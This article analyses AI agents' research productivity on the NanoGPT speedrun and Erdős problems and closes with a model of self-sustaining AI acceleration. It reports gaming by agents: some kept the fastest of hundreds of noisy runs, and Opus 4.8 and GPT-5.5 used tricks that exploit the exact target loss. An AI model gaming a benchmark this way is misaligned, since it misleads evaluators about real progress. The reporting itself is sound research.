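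In the speedrun, contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The fastest training run holds the record. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and a loss of 3.28 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% on average (geometric mean). Contestants can change nearly everything else. Results vary between runs of the same code, so the rules on the project's page, *modded nanogpt*, require enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. The code behind each record is public and the next contestant starts from it, so all contestants draw on one pool of improvements.

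### What agents have added to the record

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut training time by a factor of 31, from 45 minutes to 1.43. In April 2026 a researcher at METR, with help from an AI coding tool, rated the depth of the idea behind each record (how non-obvious it was) and classified its origin. Upgrading a software library counts as shallow, a new schedule for the batch size as moderate, and a novel way of embedding pairs of tokens as deep. The Muon optimizer counts as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models have adopted it.

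Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21 out of the 31, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of 1.5. By origin, ideas imported from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the next 57 were inventions.

Muon cut training time by 21%, a speedup of 1.27x. The 19 or so later inventions together therefore contributed about as much as Muon, at a little over 1% each. Deep ideas weren't always the most valuable. Record 12 got a 30% speedup by switching to a newly released library for computing attention.

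The official history credits four records to an AI agent together with a human. A list of records by Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, gives the size of each gain:

| Record | Agent | Main change | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distribution of work across the chips | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Faster code for calculating the loss | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | Better use of memory | 0.5% |
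| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, short texts first | 1.3% |

METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. While working on its record, Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

These gains are much smaller than Muon's 21%, but Muon was the third record, set when the code was still crude. The 37 records that people set between Hiverge's record and Station's had a median cut of 1.1%, about the same as the agents'. Nine of those 37 cut the time by more than 2%, which none of the agents' records did. But four records drawn at random from the 37 would include none of those nine 31% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that agents are worse. METR's researcher likewise concluded that four records are too few to tell whether the agents are shallow or deep ideas are scarce in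 general. The history also doesn't show what the agents' records cost, how many attempts failed, or how much the human partners did.

### What people pay for 1%

In July 2026 Cunningham, Shetty, Cheng and Rush of METR used the speedrun to estimate the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. The estimate compares two curves of progress against spending, one for people and one for the agent, that start from the same code. The agent's spending includes the cost of chips for its experiments. A straight line approximates the human curve well enough, because the agents in these tests improved the code by only a percent or two.

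The curves cross only if agents' returns diminish faster than people's. An agent that outperformed people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, so its cost per 1% would be the natural measure, as it is for people.

For the human curve, the researchers interviewed two prolific contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They asked in detail about six of these:

| Record | Cut in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
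|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Most of the time went into ideas that failed. For record 58, the contributor spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas, one of which worked.

The researchers also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes and the discussion around them. The result was 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records in the table, so the researchers multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500.

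The correction factor has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62, so its uncertainty alone allows dollar estimates from $1,600 to $3,900. The language model's estimates for single records were also poor. Its estimate for record 46 was around 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40.

The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending over the year on thinking and chatting about ideas (the main text of the post mentions only "several days"). That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the average record in the table took. If other contributors did the same, a 1% improvement costs about $5,000 with that time included.

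### A price that did not rise

According to both the interviews and the language model's estimates, the price of a 1% improvement stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, though one would expect it to rise as the easy gains run out. In Jones's equation, a constant price puts β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at about zero. The same parameter was about 0.2 for computer chips, and the usual view is that it is well above zero. METR doubts that the price would stay constant over a wider range, and the language model's estimates of hours are weak evidence that it was constant here.

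Progress was steady per hour of work but uneven from month to month. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months.

A constant price would be unlikely if the pool were running low. From record 19 to April 2026, people cut training time by 57%, equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1%. If the pool had held 168 such cuts at the start, an hour of work at the end would have found half as much as at the beginning. The data show nothing like that decline. So the pool was much larger than what people found, or their discoveries kept adding to it, or they got better at searching, perhaps with help from AI.

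If β is close to zero, an agent's contribution also doesn't shrink as human work accumulates. An agent whose improvements would have cost $3,000 of human work to find improves the code by 1.2% whether it starts working early or late.

### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. METR ran six models once each, for up to five days and about $10,000. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could test its code any number of times. Models tend to stop early, so the software kept prompting them to continue. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on experiments and the rest on running the model.

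Afterwards the researchers reran every solution that had appeared to make progress at least 40 more times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest time will record progress even if no variant is actually faster. The other four models had made real improvements, with expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300.

On the human curve, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speedup of 1.2%, or one second off the 85.56-second time. That $3,000 is worth 20 hours of a contributor's time. People had put in an estimated 1,650 hours, or $250,000, since the speedrun began.

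The post also gives the horizons of the two best models under other assumptions about the human price. Dividing a horizon by that price gives the agent's speedup at the point where the curves cross, so these figures trace out the shape of each agent's curve:

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
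| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained 0.02% between $2,300 and $9,400 of spending. At the middle price, a person paid the same additional $7,100 would have gained about 2.8%. The $14,400 figure for Opus 4.8 exceeds the intended cost of a run, so it presumably comes from extending the agent's final result as a flat line.

This is the pattern in the apple-picking model, a fast start followed by a plateau, although the start here is not especially fast. If each 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, they overtake both agents before spending reaches $200.

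Most of the improvements were small adjustments. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of the code, largely by changing the same few settings. Opus 4.8's best idea was to give the last stage of training a larger share of the schedule, which saved about 60 training steps and 0.6–0.8% of the training time. The speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed the changes for the researchers, gave the name "coolest one" to GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the data, which saved 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had found the data-loading delay by studying the timings in its own logs.

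He would have rejected some of the others. One of Opus 4.8's changes kept training until the loss happened to touch the target, and one of GPT-5.5's froze part of the model when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. These tricks exploit the exact target loss and wouldn't help anyone train another model. Without them, about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's remain, leaving speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. People would have charged about $2,250 and $1,250 for improvements of that size.

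### How much the horizons depend on the setup

The human price is based on two interviews and a language model's guesses. The researchers reply that an error in this price would shift all the horizons together and leave the comparison between models intact. Their own results only partly support this, since Opus 4.8 is ahead when the price is set at $2,500 or $10,000, but GPT-5.5 is ahead at $1,000. The researchers also expect the speedup at the crossing to change less than the horizon does. This holds for Opus 4.8 when the price rises from $2,500 to $10,000, as its speedup barely changes while its horizon more than quadruples, but both fall sharply if the price is lowered to $1,000.

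The ranking is shaky anyway because each model had only one run. The two agents differ by 0.4%, or about a third of a second. Repeating the timings removes measurement noise, but not the luck in which ideas an agent happened to try. Timing is a problem for human records too. One human record-setter reran the previous record of 86.10 seconds on a different machine and could only get 86.74, then improved this to 86.22. The 0.64-second discrepancy between the machines was larger than the 0.52-second improvement.

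METR admits that its software was inefficient and probably ran far too many experiments, but argues that a cheaper agent would have much the same horizon. The figures in the table support this. If better software had cut Opus 4.8's costs by 80%, its speedup would still have stopped at 1.44%, which people can match for $3,600, so the horizon could rise from $3,300 to $3,600 at most. But the same change would let a laboratory buy $3,300 worth of human work for $660, a difference that would show up in the cost saving but is hidden by the horizon.

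*Prime Agent* (2026) describes software of the same name that lets models run long research projects. The paper reports that in tests with three models on a variant of the speedrun, replacing this software with other software made little difference to the final records compared with the noise. This supports the view that the model determines the plateau, though the tests measured training steps, not dollars.

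A model may also have seen later improvements in its training data. In earlier trials that started from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some that people had found after that record. The researchers therefore moved the start to record 78. When asked, none of the models could name any record after that one, including Opus 4.8, whose training data extend to May 2026.

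It is harder to rule out that developers trained their models on the speedrun itself, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this. The post is inconsistent about the effect, saying in one place that such training would make the horizon too short and in another that it would make the agent look too good. Both are possible. An agent that had learned the later improvements would look better than it is, while one whose developer had already contributed the model's best ideas to the public code would find fewer improvements left to make.

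Other agents had certainly contributed to the starting code. The four records credited to agents all come before record 78 and total 3.9%, more than twice what Opus 4.8 found. Under the apple-picking model, these earlier improvements shorten the horizon. If Opus 4.8 could have found them too, it would have gained up to 5.3% from code without them, and its horizon might have been several times as long. Starting from older code would avoid this problem, but the later improvements would then be more likely to be in the models' training data.

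### Records after the test

People, or people and agents, soon made the code much faster. According to Brunborg's list, thirteen further records cut the time from 85.56 seconds to 67.56. A single entry then cut it to 39.9 by combining a new optimizer, a lookup table with 84.6 million rows and several other changes. The list doesn't attribute records to people or agents, so it doesn't show who deserves credit for that entry.

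In October 2026 Brunborg claimed 6.7 seconds, by his own measurement. He used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The researchers chose the speedrun partly because its progress had been regular: no record since January 2025 had cut the time by more than about 8%. The later cut to 39.9 seconds was 41%. At $2,500 per 1%, it would have taken $130,000 of human work, which seems very unlikely for one entry. Modeling the human curve as a straight line was reasonable in the spring of 2026, but it would have predicted the following months badly.

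These records also put a rough ceiling on λ, the agent's reach. The pool must have contained at least what people and agents have found since. Going from 85.56 to 39.9 seconds takes 76 successive cuts of 1%, and Opus 4.8 found about one and a half of them, so its reach was at most 2% of the pool, or 0.6% if Brunborg's result stands. If some of the later ideas became possible only through discoveries made after record 78, the pool was smaller and λ could be higher. The agent might also have found more if it had spent more than $10,000. Still, a reach of a few percent matches the earlier estimate for heavily tuned code, which was converted from weeks of human work, and it is far below the 50% in the worked examples.

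### Newer models, counted in steps

The models in the dollar comparison are no longer the strongest. The best evidence on newer models comes from another track of the speedrun, where contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that in 2025 agents struggled even to reproduce known speedrun records from detailed hints.

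In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published 153 runs by 18 models on this track. The starting code needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. These are some of the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result, in steps | Days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
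| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

In about the same running time, Opus 5 saved 370 steps and Opus 4.8 saved 272. Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, whereas GPT-5.5's curve in the dollar comparison was flat. None of the models reached the human record, though. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

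This table can't be used to calculate expenditure horizons, because the budgets were unequal, each entry is a model's best run, and nobody has estimated what people spend to save a step. The starting code was also much easier to improve than record 78. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% here, compared with a 1.5% cut in time when it started from record 78. The table does make it likely that a model like Fable 5 would have a longer horizon than Opus 4.8's $3,300, but it doesn't show how much longer.

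### People working with agents

All these figures describe agents working alone, but in practice people use agents as assistants. METR sketches a third curve for hybrid effort, which should lie above the other two if people use their assistants well. But METR cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it. In self-reports, people claim productivity gains of around two to four times, and METR urges caution about these too.

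*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on the optimizer track that gives some idea of what people add. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. But Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and both agents borrowed heavily from ideas that people were publishing during those weeks. Opus 4.7 found one of the most useful ideas, a variant of Muon, only because it had stopped working and looked up the latest human proposals when the staff restarted it. When the staff required the agents to use only new ideas, neither could improve on the baseline.

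GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in that experiment but only to 3,234 in the August runs. Human work can't account for all of the difference, since GPT-5.5 ran for two weeks in the spring and for about a day in August. But an agent's result on a public problem clearly depends on how much new human work it can draw on.

The human curve, conversely, includes work by speedrun contributors who used language models, so part of what the researchers priced as human labour was done with AI help. If that help got better during 2025 and 2026, it may also be why the price of a 1% improvement didn't rise.

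A proper experiment would give some contributors AI assistance and withhold it from others. This would be difficult because the effort behind each record varies so much. The six records from the interviews took between 4 and 53 hours per 1% improvement, and with that variation, detecting even a doubling of productivity would take roughly 30 records in each group. Producing them would require more than 1,000 hours of skilled work, about two thirds of the time people had spent on the speedrun by April 2026. The contributors without AI would also have to avoid using the improvements that the others publish.

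## Do agents stall on other problems, and does a new model restart them?

On the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agents cut training time by about 1% and then found almost nothing more. One contest can't show whether agents generally behave like this. If the apple-picking model is right, agents on other problems should also lead people at small budgets, fall behind at large ones, and make only limited improvements to results that have already had a lot of work. Progress should also restart when a stronger model replaces one that has stalled.

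### Whether people overtake agents at larger budgets

Cunningham and Shetty see the crossing curves in RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark comparing agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The agents improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, roughly as in the model. However, the curves would look much the same if the limit on which improvements agents can find were gradual rather than sharp, and those agents are long out of date.

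A newer comparison does not support the prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is 0% if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as when it trains on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two researchers scored 23% in about a week, while the agents scored 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

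At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, two full-time weeks of human work cost $12,000, so the two budgets were similar. If the researchers had continued at the same rate, they would have needed another 12 weeks to reach 97%, for a total cost of about $160,000. The expenditure horizon would then be at least $160,000, compared with $3,300 for the best agent on the speedrun.

This calculation rests on one week of work by two people and ignores their computing costs. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But the task has a fixed ceiling, so the size of the pool is known, which is rare, and the agents could reach at least 97% of it. The apple-picking model allows agents to reach that much, but its distinction between high and low apples hardly matters on a problem like this.

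### Gains on code that experts had already tuned

Cunningham and Shetty list several cases in which agents improved on good human work. AlphaEvolve, a Google system from June 2025, uses Gemini models to write variants of a program and builds on the best ones. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training a model while the model works on a problem. The third case is Karpathy's autoresearch experiment.

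| System | Starting point | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A kernel (a small program for one heavy calculation) used in training Gemini | 23% faster |
| AlphaEvolve | The rule that assigns jobs to Google's computers | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power recovered |
| TTT-Discover | The best human versions of TriMul, a kernel used in the protein-structure system AlphaFold | More than 15% faster |
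| Autoresearch | Karpathy's hand-tuned training code | About 11% less time to reach GPT-2's level |

All of these gains are modest, as the model predicts for heavily worked problems. The model also predicts that further spending would have achieved little, but a final figure can't show whether that is true. Karpathy's agent stopped after two days, and another two weeks might have produced nothing more or a further 11%.

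Developers also choose which results to announce. If an agent gained 20% on three problems and nothing on 47 others, the three announcements would look much like this table, although the average gain would be 1.2%. METR reported all six of its runs on the speedrun, including two whose gains disappeared on retesting, and the best run gained only a little over 1%. Selective reporting therefore makes the table a poor guide to how often agents find anything, but it doesn't weaken the claim that gains on such problems are usually small.

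The kind of improvement is more informative than its size. The engineers who set the TriMul task said that TTT-Discover's strategy resembled that of the best human entries "but executed better". Most human entries had done less to fuse complex operations, which means combining them so that the chip handles them in one step. Karpathy's agent mostly adjusted constants, and its successful changes included a new random seed, which is closer to luck than to research. He found the agents "cagey" when he gave them open-ended ideas. Both agents found improvements that people knew how to look for but hadn't fully worked through, which fits the picture of low apples that people left on the tree.

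### Large gains from slow code

Agents get their biggest speedups on programs that nobody had tuned. On AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark of numerical programs, one agent made a graph calculation run 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard linear algebra library, a change any competent programmer could have made. GSO, another 2025 benchmark, tests agents on harder software optimisation, and Cunningham and Shetty group it with benchmarks whose developers report only "surface-level speedups" and no new algorithms.

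A 142-fold speedup on slow code is therefore less impressive than a 15% improvement on the best TriMul kernel. Comparing them on one scale of "speedup" is misleading, because the factor of 142 mostly reflects how bad the starting code was.

The same problem affects the best-known comparison between model generations. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

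Speedups multiply, so counting doublings is a fairer way to compare the newer model's work with the human's than dividing 52x by 4x, which gives 13. The human's 4x is two doublings and the newer model's 52x is 5.7. If each doubling takes a person the same time, and 4x takes six hours, then a person would need 17 hours to reach 52x and about five to reach the older model's 3x.

The estimate rises if the code has a maximum speed and people slow down as they approach it. The table applies the pool equation to the number of doublings that remain:

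| Maximum possible speedup | Human hours needed to reach 52x |
|---|---|
| No maximum | 17 |
| 100x | 33 |
| 60x | 49 |

Even so, the newer model went far past the point where the older one finished on the same code. The apple-picking model predicts this if Opus 4 had already found every improvement it could. But the test doesn't favor that explanation over economic models that treat a better AI as a larger number of weaker ones, because Anthropic gives only an average for each AI model, not how the speedup grew with spending. Those economic models would explain the result just as well if Opus 4 could have reached 52x with a hundred times the budget.

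Newer models probably still make mostly shallow improvements to code, since even Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 produced no fundamentally new method in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests. Weak evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing directions. Anthropic asked models to choose the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. However, another copy of Claude judged the choices, and the moments were selected because the researchers had made mistakes, so the results don't show that the models' judgement equals the researchers'.

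### The easy Erdős problems fall first

Mathematics offers a better test of whether new models restart progress, because a problem counts as open until someone solves it, and a barely optimised starting point can't inflate the result. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of his problems on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. The problems are mostly separate and vary widely in difficulty.

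Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how the rush began. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that a model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the two had a real solution to a different problem, number 728, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Google DeepMind then ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 13 it resolved, Gemini solved four itself and found forgotten published solutions to the other nine.

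In March, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had solved about 50 of the problems with help from AI. Almost all of these had practically no literature, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. For about a month, models had been solving some problems on their own, but then they stopped. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run frontier models on every problem in the collection, and none had produced another solution by AI alone. People working with AI tools were still solving one or two.

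The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January that a database of attempts showed a success rate of 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. At that rate, attempting 650 open problems would produce about 7 to 13 solutions, and the public would hear about those but not the roughly 640 failures.

The apple-picking model predicts a burst of easy solutions followed by a stall. If AI only multiplied research effort, solutions should have kept coming. But Tao gave no budgets for the sweeps, so they could have been too small to show that the models had reached their limit. He expected the next big advance in models to solve "a few more" problems.

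Progress resumed quickly. In May, Google DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 problems. A language model proposes proofs, and Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step (The Indian Express, *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. AlphaProof Nexus also combined a model with a new search method, so it isn't clear which was responsible for the results. Cunningham and Shetty had written that a stalled agent needs either a stronger model or better supporting software. Nearly any restart would fit that description, so the one in May is only weak support for their economic model.

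Also in May, a day before DeepMind published its study, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had already given the problem plenty of attention. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, and the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human paper with this proof to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation. The result shows that models can now do more than "shallow" work in mathematics, whether or not the same is true in code optimisation.

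### Sixty-eight hard problems and five models

OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Three of the results solved Erdős problems. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, but it didn't disclose how many or what the failures cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

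Epoch AI, a research institute, then ran a test that recorded failures as well as successes. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from those still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time and no internet access. A solution counted only if the model wrote a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

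Two solutions against none could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom also describe further attempts with Astra, less systematic and with larger budgets. These are the results of all its attempts together:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
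| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every attempt, always for less than $300. Excluding its two solutions in the main run, it succeeded in eight of eight attempts. The other four models failed at both problems, for a total of eight failures. If all five models had been equally good at these problems, the chance of a split this clean would be about 1 in 13,000. So at this budget, Astra could reliably solve problems that the others couldn't.

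The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, because Bloom chose only problems that were still open. People had been running AI models on Erdős problems for months, and any problems those models had solved were ineligible, as were the three Astra had solved by 1 August. In terms of the apple-picking model, the test measures what an agent finds after other agents have picked from the tree, which makes every agent look weaker, especially the earlier ones.

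The main run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together, including the extra ones, cost over $220,000 and produced five. About eleven times the spending produced 2.5 times as many solutions, an elasticity of about 0.4. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more finds more solutions, and they note that four of the successful attempts cost more than $300.

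But the successes are concentrated at low costs. The cheapest solution to each of the five solved problems cost between $47 and $617, while roughly $3,300 was spent on each of the 63 unsolved problems. If the costs of solving the problems were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as with the gradual edge described earlier, about three more should have been solved by the $3,300 mark, but none were. This favours a fairly sharp edge, but only weakly, because five problems is a very small sample and three $1,100 attempts that each started afresh are not equivalent to one $3,300 attempt.

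Part of that edge may have little to do with mathematics. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on theorems that aren't yet in Lean's library. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra may have been able to find more solutions than it could write in Lean for $300 or even $3,000.

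### Two months later

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, on 372 problems or groups of related results. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's solution tracker, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. Epoch had already solved five of the conjectures with Astra, so 12 were new.

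Astra had failed at least twice on most of the remaining problems. After 172 failures in a row, its average chance of success per attempt on those 56 problems was probably below 1.7%. At that rate, Astra would need about 700 attempts to find 12 solutions, or around $750,000 at the average cost so far. This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that a new model restarts progress where its predecessor stalled, and it counts against treating a better model as more copies of the old one.

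This is still not a controlled comparison, because OpenAI's model didn't have to work within Epoch's software or budget and could present a proof in ordinary language. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the 372 results have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI has already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

This time, OpenAI did say how many problems it gave the model, about 4,000. The model made some progress on 372 of them (9%), and OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The gap between 45% and 9% shows how much such figures depend on which problems are chosen. For the same reason, the change from 1–2% in January to 6% in October doesn't measure how much the models improved.

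Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. OpenAI says an average result took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. The upper end is close to the $10,000 per solution in Epoch's main run with Astra. Outsiders can't check any of this yet. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims about single agents solving problems in one go as unverified until people can use the model themselves.

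Some of a new model's apparent advantage may also come from people asking questions they hadn't put to older models, or wording them better. One of Astra's August results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a kind of algebraic object that mathematicians had long looked for. thezvi relays in the blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. The older models could apparently have done it earlier if anyone had asked. The two enthusiasts who solved problem 728 found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. An agent can therefore appear to have reached its limit when it has only been given the wrong prompt. This explanation works less well for Bloom's conjectures,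 because Epoch asked Astra about them repeatedly.

The apple-picking model fits the people working on Erdős problems less well. In the model, an agent's finds only remove apples, and people continue at the same rate once it stalls. But the agent's unit distance result brought another problem within people's reach. After it, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers. Meanwhile, Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

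## When the improvements found make the agents better

Faster training helps people build better models, while solutions to Erdős problems do not. An agent that works on AI research can therefore widen the range of improvements that the next agent can find. Cunningham and Shetty include this feedback in a second version of the apple-picking model, in which the robot eats the apples it picks and grows taller. If the feedback is strong enough, it leads to *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

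### A robot that grows

Time in this version runs in generations of AI models. Each generation finds everything within its reach, because the model assumes that laboratories keep paying for agent searches until there is little left for the agents to find. People have found a share u of all the improvements that a human could find. Set human reach at 1 and let the improvements lie evenly over the tree. The total found is then

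a = λ + u·(1 − λ).

The next generation's reach depends on this total. There are no useful agents until the total passes a minimum, m, and beyond that point reach rises in proportion:

next λ = k·(a − m).

The constant k is the strength of the feedback. (Cunningham and Shetty write it as β, but it has nothing to do with how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

Suppose people have found half of everything and the minimum is 0.3. Before any agents exist, the total is 0.5, or 0.2 above the minimum, so with k = 1.2 the first agents have a reach of 0.24. They find what people had missed in this part of the tree, which raises the total to 0.62 and gives the second generation a reach of 0.38. The table continues the calculation for three values of k, on the assumption that the tree goes on above human reach with equally many improvements per unit of height:

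| Generation | Reach with k = 1.2 | Reach with k = 1.6 | Reach with k = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.08 | 8.00 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | No limit | No limit |

With k = 2.4, the second generation already finds improvements that no person could. With k = 1.2, the agents never get there.

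Cunningham and Shetty write that, with the human share held fixed, progress is self-sustaining if and only if f·k is above 1, where f is the density of improvements around the agent's current reach. In this example f is 1 everywhere, so all three columns meet the condition, including the one that stalls at 0.6.

Their own equations imply a stricter condition below human reach. If reach rises by a small amount d, the agents can search a new strip of the tree that holds f·d improvements. But people have already found the share u of these, so the total rises by only f·(1 − u)·d, and the next generation's reach rises by k times that. Each step is larger than the last only if

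k·f·(1 − u) > 1.

In the example, the left side is 0.6 for k = 1.2, 0.8 for k = 1.6 and 1.2 for k = 2.4. The extra factor remains even if the human share is held fixed, because the agents still move into parts of the tree that people have half cleared. It disappears above human reach, where people have found nothing. It would also disappear if people had found nothing lower down, but then the total would be below the minimum and there would be no agents.

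The left side works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is 0.6, each step is 0.6 times the one before, so a first step of 0.24 is followed by steps of 0.144, 0.086 and so on, for a total of 0.6. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar "recursive reproduction number" by comparing the gain from feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In that model too, self-amplifying improvement begins when the number crosses a boundary, not at a particular level of intelligence.

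Agents can still pass human reach while their steps are shrinking. With k = 1.6, the steps fall from 0.32 to 0.13 over five generations, but the fifth generation has a reach of 1.08, which is beyond human reach. The next three steps grow to 0.17, 0.26 and 0.42 because the agents are now in a part of the tree where people have found nothing. Progress could therefore slow for several generations and later accelerate.

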